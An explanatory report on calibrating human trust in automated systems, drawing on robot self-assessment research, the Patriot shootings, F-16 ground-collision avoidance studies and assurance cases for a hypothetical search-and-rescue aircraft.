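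Seeing a robot fail does not always stop people from relying on it. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had a robot guide 26 people to a meeting room, then staged an emergency. All 26 followed the robot, although half had seen it navigate badly minutes earlier. People who believe they are in danger may follow any guide that seems to know the way out, so the result is stronger evidence of misuse than of high trust.

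False alarms and misses affect operators differently. In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) had 32 students do a tracking task while an imperfect alarm helped them monitor a second system. An alarm prone to false alarms hurt overall performance more than one prone to misses. False alarms changed both how the students responded to the alarm and how much they relied on its silence, while misses seemed to affect only their reliance on its silence. Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and the designers of automatic ground-collision avoidance for fighter jets had to take this into account.

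This biases the rescue coordinator's trust in the aircraft. The aircraft raises about five false alarms per search, and the coordinator learns of each one within a minute or so, but may never learn of a missed walker. The coordinator's trust will therefore depend mainly on false alarms, which each use a few minutes of battery, and hardly at all on misses, even though a missed walker could die. If engineers responded to complaints by raising the detection threshold, false alarms would fall and trust would probably rise, but the aircraft would find fewer people.

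Mistakes about a system's ability do more harm when workload is high. In *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Wickens and Dixon (2007) pooled 35 results from 20 studies and estimated that an aid less than about 70% reliable was worse than no aid. Reliability affected performance more when workload was high, which suggests that busy people depended on the aid even when it was poor. A coordinator with four ground teams on the radio has little time to check the aircraft's reports, and so has more reason to accept them.

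### The Patriot shootings

The Patriot missile system's attacks on two friendly aircraft in 2003 are a well-known case of misuse, though official findings place much of the responsibility above the operators' level. The UK Ministry of Defence's inquiry into the loss of one of the aircraft, a British Tornado, found that Patriot's software had classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The criteria were very broad. The Tornado also failed to answer the radio signal that identifies friendly aircraft, probably because its equipment had lost power.

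The crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than spotting false alarms. Their battery was also missing some of its communications equipment, so they had a poorer picture of the airspace. The inquiry concluded that if they had held fire, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, reported in 2005 that the Patriot's largely automatic operation was designed for heavy missile attacks. In Iraq the attacks were sparse, and the board estimated about 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. At that ratio, a crew should be much less ready to believe the word "missile" on the screen than it would be in a heavy attack.

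The same trust in the same software could be well calibrated in one war and far too high in another, because the share of missile warnings that are correct depends on how many friendly flights there are per missile. Suppose the software recognises every real missile and mistakes one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile. With ten friendly flights per missile, 99% of its missile warnings would be correct. With 4,000 friendly flights per missile, it would raise four false warnings for each correct one, so only 20% would be correct. To make 90% of warnings correct at that ratio, it would have to misclassify no more than one friendly flight in 36,000.

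The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control. That helps only if they have information the software lacks, or time to obtain it. Parasuraman and Riley distinguish misuse from "abuse", in which designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance. Abuse describes the Patriot case at least as well as misuse does, because the crews largely did what the Army had trained them to do.

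### How a robot estimates its own chances

One way to calibrate trust is to have the system estimate its chance of succeeding at a task, which researchers call competence (or competency) self-assessment. In *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) describe the most developed version, Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, which divides the assessment into five questions: whether the system has understood the task, whether its model of the world is valid, how good its planning software is, what outcomes it can expect, and how well it has performed before. They have worked out only two in detail, the expected outcomes and the quality of the planning software.

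To assess expected outcomes, the robot's software goes through four steps:

1. The operator sets a target, such as searching at least 95 of the 100 cells.
2. The software simulates the mission many times, with random variation in things like wind.
3. It compares the simulated outcomes with the target.
4. It turns the comparison into a score and reports it, usually as a phrase such as "good confidence".

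Conlon, Acharya and colleagues (2025), in *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system*, calculate the score as

(*U* − *L*) / (*U* + *L*).

Here *L* is the average shortfall below the target, counting successful runs as 0. *U* is the average surplus above the target, counting failed runs as 0. It includes an extra 1 for each successful run, so a run that exactly meets the target counts as 1. The score ranges from −1 to +1.

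Suppose the search aircraft simulates 20 flights. Twelve search all 100 cells, four search 96 and four search only 85. Then

*U* = (12 × 6 + 4 × 2) / 20 = 4 and *L* = (4 × 10) / 20 = 2,

so the score is 2/6 ≈ 0.33, which counts as "good". If the four failed flights had searched 94 cells instead of 85, *L* would be 0.2 and the score about 0.9, or "very good". Yet 80% of the simulated flights succeed in both cases. The score takes account of how badly a mission might fail, which is useful, but a coordinator who needs a 90% chance of success cannot read that chance from it.

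Conlon and colleagues tested the method on a simulated fixed-wing aircraft that had 60 seconds to visit up to six targets. The software simulated 25 flights in calm air and 25 in a wind of about 7 m/s.

| Operator's question | Confidence in calm air | Confidence in wind |
|---|---|---|
| Will it finish with at least 40% of its battery? | Very good | Very bad |
| Will it reach its first target within 20 seconds? | Very good | Very good |
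| Will it visit at least three targets? | Very good | Fair |
| Will it visit at least four targets? | Very bad | Very bad |

These answers are more useful than one general rating because wind greatly affects the battery but hardly affects whether the aircraft reaches the first target in time. But the phrases could easily mislead. In calm air, the simulated flights ended with 52% of the battery on average, with a standard deviation of 23 points. If the results were roughly normally distributed, the aircraft had only about a 70% chance of finishing with at least 40%, which the software would call "very good".

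Twenty-five simulated flights is also a small sample. Even if all 25 succeeded and the simulator were perfect, we could conclude only that the success rate is above about 89%. It would be better to report the number of runs and the proportion that succeeded alongside the phrase. *A Framework for Robot Self-Assessment of Expected Task Performance* (2022) describes a similar method that also estimates where in a task the robot is most likely to fail. That estimate could help the coordinator decide which cells to give to people on foot.

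### Whether the reports help people decide

*A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2022) summarises the largest of these experiments with people, in which 255 participants decided whether to dispatch a simulated delivery truck on each of 40 tasks. Some saw the truck's expected-outcome score, the score for its planning software, or both. Seeing these reports strongly improved the total delivery score, had a weaker positive effect on stated trust, and hardly changed how long participants took to decide.

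The grid experiment gave a similar result for participants who could switch control during the task. People also tended to follow the ratings whether or not they were accurate, so a random rating of "very good" could lead someone to hand over a task the robot was likely to fail. Conlon and his colleagues later reported improvements in both performance and trust in *I'm Confident This Will End Poorly* (2022), so the small effect on trust in the first experiment may partly reflect its design.

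These studies are good evidence that accurate reports can improve decisions in simple simulated tasks, but weaker evidence that they can do so in a rescue, where the coordinator has other sources of information and a wrong decision has worse consequences than losing bonus points.

### Reassessing during the mission

A report made before launch becomes outdated if conditions change. Simulating the mission again every second would keep the report current but take far too much computing. In *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023) therefore have the software repeat the simulation only when events differ from its predictions.

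The software saves what the first set of simulations predicted for each moment. During the mission, it compares each observation with the prediction for that time and calculates a surprise index, the total probability of all outcomes less likely than the one observed. If the index falls below a threshold, the software simulates the rest of the mission from the current position and reports a new score.

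For example, the search aircraft's simulations might predict that it will have searched 50 cells after 18 minutes, with a standard deviation of 4. If it has searched only 40, it is 2.5 standard deviations behind. The probability of a result at least that far from the prediction, in either direction, is about 1.2%. Because this is below a threshold of 5%, the software would simulate the remaining 22 minutes again, and the coordinator might learn that the aircraft will probably not finish.

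Conlon and colleagues tested reassessment with a simulated robot that chose which of three places to deliver cargo to, making 100 attempts under each condition. When obstacles moved without warning after the start, the robot that reassessed its chances made significantly more deliveries than one that assessed them only once. When nothing changed, the two did equally well. The reassessing robot's confidence also rose after obstacles disappeared. This could help prevent disuse, because an operator who has taken control might otherwise never learn that the robot can manage again.

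The same researchers then used a real wheeled robot. In *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024) describe 20 simulated and 20 real drives under each of three conditions: the robot's model included a rough patch on the route, the model left it out, or something unexpected blocked the way. Observations matched predictions significantly better when the model was accurate, in both the simulated and the real drives.

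In ten live demonstrations, a cardboard box blocked the robot's path. The robot stopped, simulated the rest of its drive and reported "very bad confidence". The supervisor steered it round the box and handed back control, and the robot then reported "very good confidence" and reached its goal. But the supervisor was the paper's first author, who knew exactly what the reports meant, so the demonstrations are weak evidence of how other operators would respond.

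Simulation time is a serious limitation. Each comparison with the predictions took 0.003 seconds, but each new set of simulations took 46 seconds on average. A wheeled robot can stop and wait, but a fixed-wing aircraft cannot, and at 15 m per second it would travel almost 700 m in that time.

A sensitive threshold can also cause needless reassessments. If the software checks three independent coordinates each second at a threshold of 5%, about one check in seven will trigger a reassessment even when the model is exactly right. In their simulations, the researchers assumed a minimum spread in the predicted positions to guard against an overconfident model. This minimum also reduces needless reassessments, but it makes small departures harder to detect.

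The group's later work is more realistic. In *Evaluating a Competency-Aware Robot for an Autonomous Exploration Mission*, 21 people used a live robot of this kind to explore an area while doing other tasks. The robot also went to the Mars Desert Research Station, where a crew of six lived for two weeks as if on Mars and wore spacesuits outside (University of Colorado Boulder, 2024). *Competency-Aware Collaborative Robotic Surface Exploration* (Conlon, Sawicki et al., 2025) describes that expedition. A trial by researchers outside the group, with rescue coordinators as operators, would be a stronger test than another of the group's own.

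### When the robot's model is wrong

If a robot simulates its mission with a wrong model of the world, its estimate of its chances of success will also be wrong. Suppose worn propellers have cut the search aircraft's speed from 12 m per second to 8, but its model still assumes 12. All its simulated flights may land by minute 38, within the battery's 40-minute limit, while the real flight would need 57 minutes. Running a million simulations would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be wrong because every simulation would assume the old speed.

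Israelsen and Ahmed acknowledge that their scores assume the model describes the task perfectly. Israelsen and colleagues add that it is generally hard to tell whether a self-assessment is correct. People tend to follow self-assessments even when the assessments are wrong, so a confident self-assessment from a bad model could be worse than none.

A flawed report can still be better than the coordinator's own guess, which also depends on a model, often a cruder one. A coordinator who expects a 91.5% success rate in any wind would benefit from software that predicts a lower rate in strong wind, even if it predicts 70% when the true rate is 60%. Both figures are well below the 90% the coordinator needs.

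Comparing predictions with observations would soon reveal the effect of the worn propellers, since the aircraft would be 720 m behind its predicted position after three minutes of straight flight. But the comparison only shows that something is wrong, and the software must also correct its model before a new simulation is useful. In the live demonstrations, the robot identified the box from tags on it, and a motion-capture system gave its exact position. Without such help, the researchers point out, a sensor might not distinguish a cardboard box from a concrete block of the same size, although a robot can drive over the cardboard box much more easily.

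In *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking* (2023), Cao, Gautam and colleagues rely less on simulation. Engineers list the assumptions behind the robot's software, such as that its wheels grip or its camera is level, and write a check for each. The robot then estimates its performance from past cases in which similar assumptions held or failed. The method predicted performance accurately in two simulated navigation tasks and on a real robot that arranged blocks on a table. It can detect a broken assumption without identifying the cause, but only if an engineer listed that assumption.

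Engineers can also check the reports against outcomes. If the aircraft reports a 95% chance of success on many flights, about 95% of them should succeed. Confirming this takes as many flights as any other test of a 95% success rate, and the team would need more flights to check each of the other confidence levels the aircraft reports. The reported chance must also be higher for missions that are more likely to succeed. An aircraft that always reported 91.5% would be right on average over all winds but wouldn't help the operator decide when to fly.

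In *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment*, Cao, Crandall and Goodrich (2023) add a second assessment that estimates whether the robot's first prediction is correct. This can help when the first prediction goes wrong in a recognisable pattern. But the second assessment needs its own evidence, which may not exist for conditions the robot has never met.

New conditions are a particular problem for perception. *Competency-Aware Planning for Probabilistically Safe Navigation Under Perception Uncertainty* (2024) notes that navigation software generally relies on uncertainty estimates that work poorly on data unlike its training data. The paper proposes a measure based on how well software can reconstruct an image, both as a whole and by region. This measure might pick out a silver survival blanket as a badly reconstructed region, but it might miss a walker whom the software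 mistakes for a familiar kind of rock.

None of these checks deals well with a walker the aircraft misses. With one person in 100 cells, a detector that cannot see people at all gives the same result as a perfect one in 99 of them. False alarms help somewhat. If the software normally raises one in 5% of empty cells, the chance of none in 99 is only 0.6%, so a search with no alarms at all is a reason to suspect the detector. But if the detector fails only in the ten wooded cells, the chance of no false alarms there is about 60% even when it works, so their absence is almost no evidence of a fault.

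The team could get better evidence by putting a dummy dressed like the walker in one of the wooded cells before the search. If the aircraft's model assumes that it detects 98% of people there, the chance of missing the dummy is only 2%, so a miss should trigger a reassessment. The coordinator would then have a reason to doubt the aircraft's reports from the woods while there was still time to send people in on foot.

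## How fighter pilots came to trust automatic ground-collision avoidance

The F-16 fighter has a much simpler autonomous system than the search aircraft, and its pilots have come to trust it. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, pulls up, and returns control to the pilot. It is meant to prevent "controlled flight into terrain", in which a pilot flies an undamaged aircraft into the ground, often while disoriented, distracted or unconscious after a tight turn. Such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. The company developed the system with NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL).

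Pilots initially put up "fierce resistance", according to ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a presentation for air safety investigators. Few wanted a computer to take the controls of a fighter.

### One map and one manoeuvre

Niedober, Ho and colleagues, in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, describe how the system works:

1. It uses the aircraft's navigation system to find its position over a stored digital map of the terrain.
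2. It projects the aircraft's path over the map.
3. It works out a profile of the nearby ground from the aircraft's position and current manoeuvre.
4. It compares the path with the profile.
5. If a collision is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, or five times the force of gravity. It returns control as soon as the danger has passed.

The system finds hills on a map rather than with a camera, so it will not react to a new mast that is not on the map. It does not avoid other aircraft, and it cannot turn along a valley, choose a new route or finish the mission for an unconscious pilot. It acts only on how little time is left to avoid hitting the ground, and does not detect whether the pilot is conscious.

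Because the system's task is so narrow, its engineers avoid some of the hardest problems that arise in specifying the search aircraft. They need an accurate map, an accurate position and a good model of one manoeuvre. They do not have to define what counts as a disoriented pilot or what a hill looks like in pixels.

### Why avoiding a collision comes last

The designers ranked three principles:

1. **Do no harm.** The system must not hurt the pilot or damage the aircraft.
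2. **Do not impede.** It must not interfere with the mission.
3. **Avoid collision.** It must keep the aircraft from hitting the ground.

Putting collision avoidance last makes sense because pilots can switch the system off. Suppose one design would prevent 98% of these crashes if it were always on, but it interrupts so many attack runs that pilots use it on only half their flights. If crashes are equally likely on all flights, it would prevent 49% of them. A design that waits longer to act, and so prevents only 90%, would do much better if pilots always left it on.

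Older systems only warned the pilot, and Niedober and colleagues report that pilots turned them off because of unnecessary warnings. A study for the US Department of Defense in 2005 and 2006 found that the rate of controlled flight into terrain had not changed despite the addition of many warning systems.

### The 1.5-second budget

To satisfy the second principle, the engineers had to find out when a pull-up would annoy a pilot. Earlier efforts had defined this by height above the ground, but in 1997 flight tests the Auto-GCAS team measured time instead. Pilots flew towards terrain under various conditions and pulled up when they reached their comfort limit. They then rated how anxious they had felt at that moment, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended.

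The results gave a "nuisance budget", the time between the moment pilots stop regarding a pull-up as a nuisance and the last moment the aircraft can still clear the ground. A budget of 1.5 seconds was a good approximation for all conditions. Niedober and colleagues expect it to hold for other aircraft too, because the calculation of the last possible moment already accounts for each aircraft's manoeuvrability.

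The system has to start early enough to allow for errors in the map, the aircraft's position and the model of the pull-up, and all these errors have to fit within the 1.5 seconds. Over flat ground, the time they use up is roughly

total height error / rate of descent.

Suppose an F-16 dives at 200 m per second at an angle of 30°, so it loses 100 m of height every second. If the map may be wrong by 30 m, the estimated height by 20 m and the model of the pull-up by 40 m, the system must start the pull-up 90 / 100 = 0.9 seconds before the last possible moment, which is late enough for the pilot to accept. With a cruder map that may be wrong by 100 m, it would have to start 1.6 seconds before, slightly too early for the pilot.

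Shallow descents are harder. At an angle of 5°, the aircraft loses only about 17 m of height per second, or 26 m in 1.5 seconds. Even with the better map, the system would pull up more than five seconds early. Engineers who cannot reduce the errors must choose between annoying the pilot and starting the pull-up late, and under the ranking they should start late.

Niedober and colleagues also use the budget to argue that no warning system can avoid nuisance warnings. Earlier research had found that an alert pilot needs at least 2 seconds to begin a proper recovery reliably, so a useful warning must come at least 2 seconds before the last possible moment to recover. Pilots regard anything more than 1.5 seconds before that moment as too early, and only an automatic recovery can wait long enough to satisfy them.

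The argument is less conclusive than it looks because the tests measured when pilots would pull up, and pilots may tolerate an early warning tone more readily than an early takeover. But pilots did switch off the older warnings, and a warning cannot help an unconscious pilot.

### Thirty years of development

Work on the system began in 1984. The first version measured the aircraft's distance from the ground with a radar altimeter and worked only in a limited range of flight conditions. Engineers added the digital map between 1990 and 1992, but for years the system was used mainly to support other tests. The US Air Force had run out of money for it by 1996, and Sweden joined the programme to keep it going. In 2003 the US Secretary of Defense ordered the armed services to halve their accidents. The 2005–2006 study concluded that fighters could meet this target only with Auto-GCAS.

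The final series of tests ended in 2010. Air Combat Command, which oversees the US Air Force's fighter units, reports 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 flights without a failure. If the pull-ups were independent, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.18%. But there were about 16 pull-ups per flight, and those on the same flight shared an aircraft and probably the same weather and terrain. If we count each flight as a single trial, we can be 95% confident only that fewer than 2.9% of flights would include a failure. Both estimates apply to real emergencies only if the test conditions resembled them.

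The Air Force began using the system in late 2014. By 2016 it had fitted more than 600 F-16s.

### What the test pilots and engineers thought

Before the system entered service, researchers studied the people who had developed and tested it. Koltai, Ho and colleagues report on 15 test pilots in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*. Niedober and colleagues surveyed 15 engineers and interviewed 12 of them.

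Both groups rated how much automation they would accept on a scale from 1 to 10. Most pilots (65%) and engineers (80%) chose level 7, at which the computer does the whole job and then tells the human what it did. The pilots' choice is surprising because their profession values being in control, although all of them had already flown with the system.

*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) found that the test pilots trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. They also trusted it because it reliably prevented crashes and used the manoeuvre pilots learn in training. When asked to predict the pilots' trust, one engineer similarly gave separate answers for trust that the system would save the aircraft and trust that it would not interfere with the mission.

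The pilots had some trust in the system before they flew with it because they respected the engineers. They also said they were more likely to trust a new technology if another pilot presented it. Rumours reduced trust. After an F-16 crashed, some people believed that the system did not work, but that aircraft did not have it.

Koltai and colleagues asked the pilots to mark their trust on a graph against the system's capability. The 11 who completed it began by trusting the system too little and ended only slightly below the line representing perfect calibration. The pilots called this caution "healthy skepticism". However, the pilots estimated the capability themselves, so one who overestimated it and trusted the system accordingly would still have appeared well calibrated. Koltai and colleagues also acknowledge that people involved in developing a system may view it too favourably.

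### Three years with operational pilots

A field study from 2015 to 2018 is better evidence, because it covered pilots who had played no part in the system's development. Lyons (2021), in *Trust Research in AFRL*, summarises it:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots surveyed | 142 | 100 | 77 |
| Pilots interviewed | 168 | 131 | 103 |
| Trust | Varied widely, moderate at best | Moderate to high | Very high and universal |
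| Pilots who had experienced an activation | About 10% | About 20% | About 34% |

In its first year, Auto-GCAS made many errors, pilots knew little about it, and some units flew with it switched off. Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) nevertheless judged in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* that pilots generally trusted it appropriately that year. This judgment is consistent with the early problems, because moderate trust is appropriate for a system that still makes errors. Pilots often attributed the errors to faulty hardware, so they did not lose confidence in the method.

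Lyons identifies the rescue of a student pilot as the tipping point. On 5 May 2016, the student lost consciousness during a training flight in Arizona. The F-16 dived while the instructor, in another aircraft, called for the student to pull up. The system began its recovery at 8,760 feet (2.7 km) and 652 knots, according to the pilots' blog Fighter Sweep. At that speed, a 5 g pull-up follows a curve with a radius of about 2.3 km, so an aircraft diving vertically would lose most of its height before levelling out. The student woke during the recovery and pulled harder.

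A video from the student's cockpit display spread through the pilot community. Even by the third year, about two-thirds of pilots had never experienced an activation, so much of their trust came from videos, stories and training. Pilots also practised with a related function that lets them start a recovery themselves, which made the manoeuvre familiar.

The study cannot show exactly how much each of these things contributed, because they all happened over the same period. The number of participants also fell each year, and trust would appear to rise if sceptical pilots were less likely to take part. But the change from moderate to almost universal trust is probably too large for falling participation to explain all of it.

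Pilots' trust grew even though they became concerned in the second year about a new kind of unnecessary activation. By the third year, engineers were preparing a fix, and pilots could predict and control the problem. This fits the earlier finding that people will rely on imperfect automation if they know its faults.

F-16 pilots also receive much better feedback than the rescue coordinator, because they feel every unnecessary pull-up and hear of every crash.

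### What twelve saves prove

Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that the head of the company's Israeli branch gave the same figures as a minimum in December 2026. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives an older count of 11 aircraft and 12 pilots.

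AFRL also states that the system can prevent 98% of these crashes. Lyons and colleagues say more cautiously that the designers intended it to prevent up to 98% of past incidents. Twelve saves are too few to confirm the figure. Even if the system had worked in all 12 emergencies it faced, the zero-failure formula would support only the claim that it prevents more than about 78% of such crashes. The count also leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent, and one such crash would lower the observed rate to 12 in 13, or 92%.

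The saves are still good evidence that the system is worth having. It has prevented the kind of crash that has killed pilots in aircraft without it, and pilots now seldom see it as an obstacle. Militaries also consider it worth having. Israel is spending tens of millions of dollars to buy it for its F-16s. The US Navy will begin installing it on two other types of jet, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*.

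Taiwan asked the US Air Force to speed up installation of the collision-avoidance system after one of Taiwan's F-16s crashed into the sea in January 2026. Its older F-16s have analogue flight-control computers, which engineers must partly replace with digital ones before installing the system. This has delayed completion from 2026 to 2028, as 自由時報's *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026) reports.

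### Signs of over-trust

A pilot who expects the system to prevent every crash may take more risks. Three of the 15 test pilots said Auto-GCAS would change how they flew, and one said it had made them more comfortable flying low. Others thought that their colleagues needed the system but that they themselves did not, an attitude that could lead to disuse.

The display shows two arrowheads, called chevrons, that move in from the sides as a collision becomes more likely and meet when the system takes over. They make the system predictable and let the pilot pull up first. But they may also encourage pilots to fly lower, because they show how much closer to the ground the pilot can fly before the system acts. The test pilots disagreed about whether the chevrons should be on by default.

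By the third year of the field study, units had made the chevrons part of their training for strafing, in which a pilot dives to fire at targets on the ground. The practice is risky if pilots use the chevrons to dive closer rather than to break off earlier. Lyons and colleagues point out that the design assumes pilots will fly as they did before they had the system.

Pilots would have to become much more reckless to cancel out the system's benefit. If it prevents 98% of crashes, they would have to get into 50 times as many emergencies for crashes to return to their old level. If it prevents only 78%, about 4.5 times as many would be enough. The danger is greatest for a pilot who relies on the system where it offers no protection, such as near a mast missing from the map.

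### From hills to other aircraft

Researchers also interviewed 131 F-16 pilots and 35 F-22 pilots about two more ambitious systems. One, which engineers had already flight-tested, was designed to keep aircraft from colliding with each other. The other was an autonomous wingman, an uncrewed aircraft that would fly itself and take high-level orders from a pilot. The pilots read a short description of each system and named the biggest barriers to trusting it.

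| | Ground-collision avoidance | Air-collision avoidance | Autonomous wingman |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What it must perceive** | Its position over a stored map | Other aircraft, which can turn at any moment | Anything that matters to the mission |
| **What it can do** | One pull-up | Manoeuvres to avoid another aircraft | A wide range of actions |
| **Pilots' main concerns** | Unnecessary pull-ups | Interference in close flying, unreliable data links | Extra workload, reliability, no human making decisions |

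Pilots feared that air-collision avoidance would stop them from flying close to other aircraft in training and combat, or steer them into one aircraft while avoiding another. Collisions with aircraft are harder to predict than collisions with the ground, because the other aircraft may manoeuvre. One that suddenly accelerates sideways at 5 g will be about 55 m from its predicted position after 1.5 seconds. That error is large for aircraft in close formation, so engineers cannot reuse the safety margins that worked for ground-collision avoidance. It would help if aircraft shared data about their movements, but enemy aircraft will not do so.

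Even so, many pilots valued the system as a last resort. After the interviews, an expert showed them a video of a successful test, and their trust rose almost at once. This suggests that videos are persuasive, but one success is weak evidence of how often the system works. Showing failures as well would give pilots a better idea of its limits.

### Whether the lessons extend to autonomous wingmen

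The pilots thought a wingman could be useful because it could carry extra weapons and sensors, jam enemy missile defences and attack targets too dangerous for a crewed aircraft. But they expected directing it to add to an already heavy workload. They also doubted it could adapt to new situations, and worried about hacking and who would be accountable for its actions.

The US military calls aircraft of this kind collaborative combat aircraft. In *Autonomous Drones Will Not Replace Fighter Pilots, They Will Be Their Wingmen*, Moscioni (2025) expects them to work alongside pilots, which makes the pilots' concerns important to the aircraft's success.

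Designers could use the Auto-GCAS method for some of an autonomous wingman's functions. For example, they could measure how close pilots let another aircraft come before turning away, and set the wingman's minimum distance accordingly. No similar test would give a single threshold for choosing which target to attack. Pilots would also get poorer feedback about the wingman's errors than they do with Auto-GCAS, because the wingman might overlook an enemy aircraft without the pilot ever finding out.

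Some evidence suggests that pilots can judge autonomous systems individually. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* describes a study of fighter pilots working with several drones, in which an unreliable drone did not reduce trust in the others. It did increase the pilots' workload, their main concern about wingmen. Lyons, who took part in the research, cautioned that other researchers need to repeat it.

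Pilots may also judge a wingman differently as it develops. Interviews with 14 US Air Force pilots in *The Complex Relationship of AI Ethics and Trust in Human–AI Teaming* suggested that they saw themselves as the machine's parents. They would feel responsible for its behaviour and might forgive unethical actions at first, but would probably lose trust if it acted unethically once they considered it mature. This issue never arose with Auto-GCAS because it has only one action to choose.

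Flight experience will probably matter more than descriptions and videos. A US Navy tactics instructor made this case in TWZ's *Navy Fighter Pilots Need To Gain Trust In Pilotless Wingmen*, arguing that pilots must be able to trust drones as much as human wingmen. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 200 hours of test flights from 2021 to 2023 with an aircraft that can fly with or without a pilot. It describes trust as rising and falling with changing conditions, so a single rating at the end of a test programme could miss much of that variation.

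Pilots also have to decide how closely to watch the machine. *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (2026) examines this for fighters flown by software while the pilot handles other tasks. Pilots gain little from the software if they have to watch it constantly, but they may miss an error if they never check it. Auto-GCAS largely avoids this trade-off because it needs no supervision until it acts.

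The rescue team could apply the comfort-limit test to its battery rule. Experienced drone pilots could fly the search aircraft by hand in different winds and turn for home when they became uneasy, and the team could record how much energy remained. If the pilots usually turned back with 20% more energy than they needed, a fallback that turned back with 50% more would seem overcautious, and coordinators might start overriding it. The team would also learn of any winds in which the pilots turned back too late. In those winds, it should follow the energy calculation instead of the pilots' comfort.

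## Deciding that the evidence is enough to deploy

The rescue team now has trial flights, a proof that the aircraft stops before a cliff, a monitor with a fallback, and exercises with coordinators. The team can't decide whether to start using the aircraft from any one of these alone. Engineers often combine such evidence in an assurance case, which Tate defines as a collection of explicit arguments that a system is trustworthy enough for its intended use. They are routine in safety engineering and cybersecurity, and the standards bodies ISO and IEEE prefer them for showing that engineered systems and software are trustworthy.

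### An assurance case for the search aircraft

An assurance case starts with a top claim, divides it into narrower claims and gives evidence for each. Here the top claim is that the aircraft is trustworthy enough to search the team's own hills in daylight, without fog and in winds of up to 10 m/s, while a ground team searches the woods. The narrower claims follow Tate's three conditions.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption that would sink it |
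|---|---|---|
| **Mission success:** the aircraft and ground team find the walker on at least 90% of searches. | In trials, the aircraft found 98% of volunteers on open ground and 85% in shade. The ground team found 70% in woods. | People go missing in the same mix of terrain as in the team's records. |
| **Harm:** the aircraft injures someone on at most one flight in 100,000. | With the monitor, one flight in 1,000 ends in a dangerous failure. About one such failure in 100 would injure somebody. | Hardly anyone is underneath the aircraft. |
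| **Correct use:** coordinators send people to recheck every cell that the camera saw badly. | Coordinators did so in full-length exercises. | They will do the same in a real rescue. |

On the team's usual terrain, these rates give the 92.6% calculated earlier. If half the area were wooded and only 30% open, the figure would fall to 81.4% and the claim would be false.

A less obvious weakness in the claim about harm is that the ground team, which the mission needs to succeed, also puts people under the aircraft. If their presence raised the chance that a dangerous failure injures somebody from 1% to 5%, the injury rate would be five times the limit. Engineers who worked on each claim separately could easily overlook this. The simplest remedy is to keep the aircraft away from the woods while people are searching there. The success rate would stay at 92.6%, because it was calculated with only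 the ground team searching the woods, but the specification would have to change, since it requires the aircraft to search all 100 cells.

Doubts about separate claims also add up. If the team is 95% sure of each of the three claims, its confidence that all of them are true could be as low as 85%. With ten claims, it could be as low as 50%.

Tate notes that a project has several decision points, each with its own implied assurance case. Before the first trial over an empty hill, the team needs evidence that the aircraft will not hurt anyone, but does not yet need evidence that it can find people.

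### What each audience needs to know

The coordinator needs detection rates for each kind of ground and a map of what the camera could not see to decide which cells to cross off this afternoon. The head of the rescue service, like a military commander, decides whether the team should have the aircraft, and can use the 92.6% average for that decision.

An aviation regulator needs to know that the aircraft complies with the law and rarely endangers people below, but may not need to know how many walkers it finds. Tate notes that a body protecting the public may tolerate less risk of injury than an insurer or a manufacturer.

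Hikers share the risk of a crash but gain nothing from the aircraft unless they get lost. Few of them could check a proof about braking distances, so they have to decide whether to trust the people who can. Published accident reports and a regulator with no stake in the aircraft would help. The presence of the crew's relatives on American Airlines' 737 Max flight was weaker evidence, because it showed only that the crew was confident, and the crew had not redesigned the plane.

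Each audience can have its own argument, but they all have to be consistent. If a manufacturer tells the regulator that the hillside will be nearly empty and tells the rescue team that people can work beneath the aircraft, it has given at least one of them a false assurance.

### Confirmation bias and its remedies

People who set out to show that an aircraft is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, criticized safety cases, which are assurance cases about harm, for this in 2011. She argued that engineers should try to show that the system is unsafe.

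The usual example is a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The fleet had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review concluded in 2009 that the people responsible for it had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, after more than 30 years of flying, and had treated the work largely as paperwork. They missed the chance to find the design flaws that led to the fire.

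One remedy is to write down, next to each claim, whatever could make it false, and to record how the team dealt with it. For the search aircraft, one entry would be "People may be underneath." This makes it harder to forget a doubt that someone has raised. It helps less with doubts nobody has thought of, and the people writing the list may prefer to include doubts they can answer.

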